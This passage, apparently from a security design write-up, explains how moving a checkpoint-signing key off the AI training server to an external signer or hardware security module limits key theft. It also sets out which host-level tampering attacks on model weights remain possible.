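A host that can break both confidential VMs on a server can steal the signing key even if the signer has its own VM. Moving the signer to another machine, under another organisation's physical control, prevents this because even an attacker with complete control of the training server wouldn't find the key there. The signer could be the external key service described earlier or a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs with them.

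An attacker who steals an attestation key can still misuse the external signer. The signer relies on attestation to identify the training VM, so the attacker can impersonate that VM and request signatures without running it. Accepting attestations only from a list of known chips limits this attack, and a log records every request.

Moving the signer also prevents it from reading the checkpoint buffer. A developer could have a small program at VMPL0 lock and hash the buffer, then send the record to the external signer with a fresh report marked VMPL0. The external signer would check the report, the firmware version and the chip's identifier before signing. The parts exist, but nobody seems to have combined them. With this design, a compromised guest kernel couldn't steal the key or submit a digest without the data behind it. A host that broke the confidential VM could still change the weights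 before the program hashed them or make the program report a false digest, and the external signer would sign the result.
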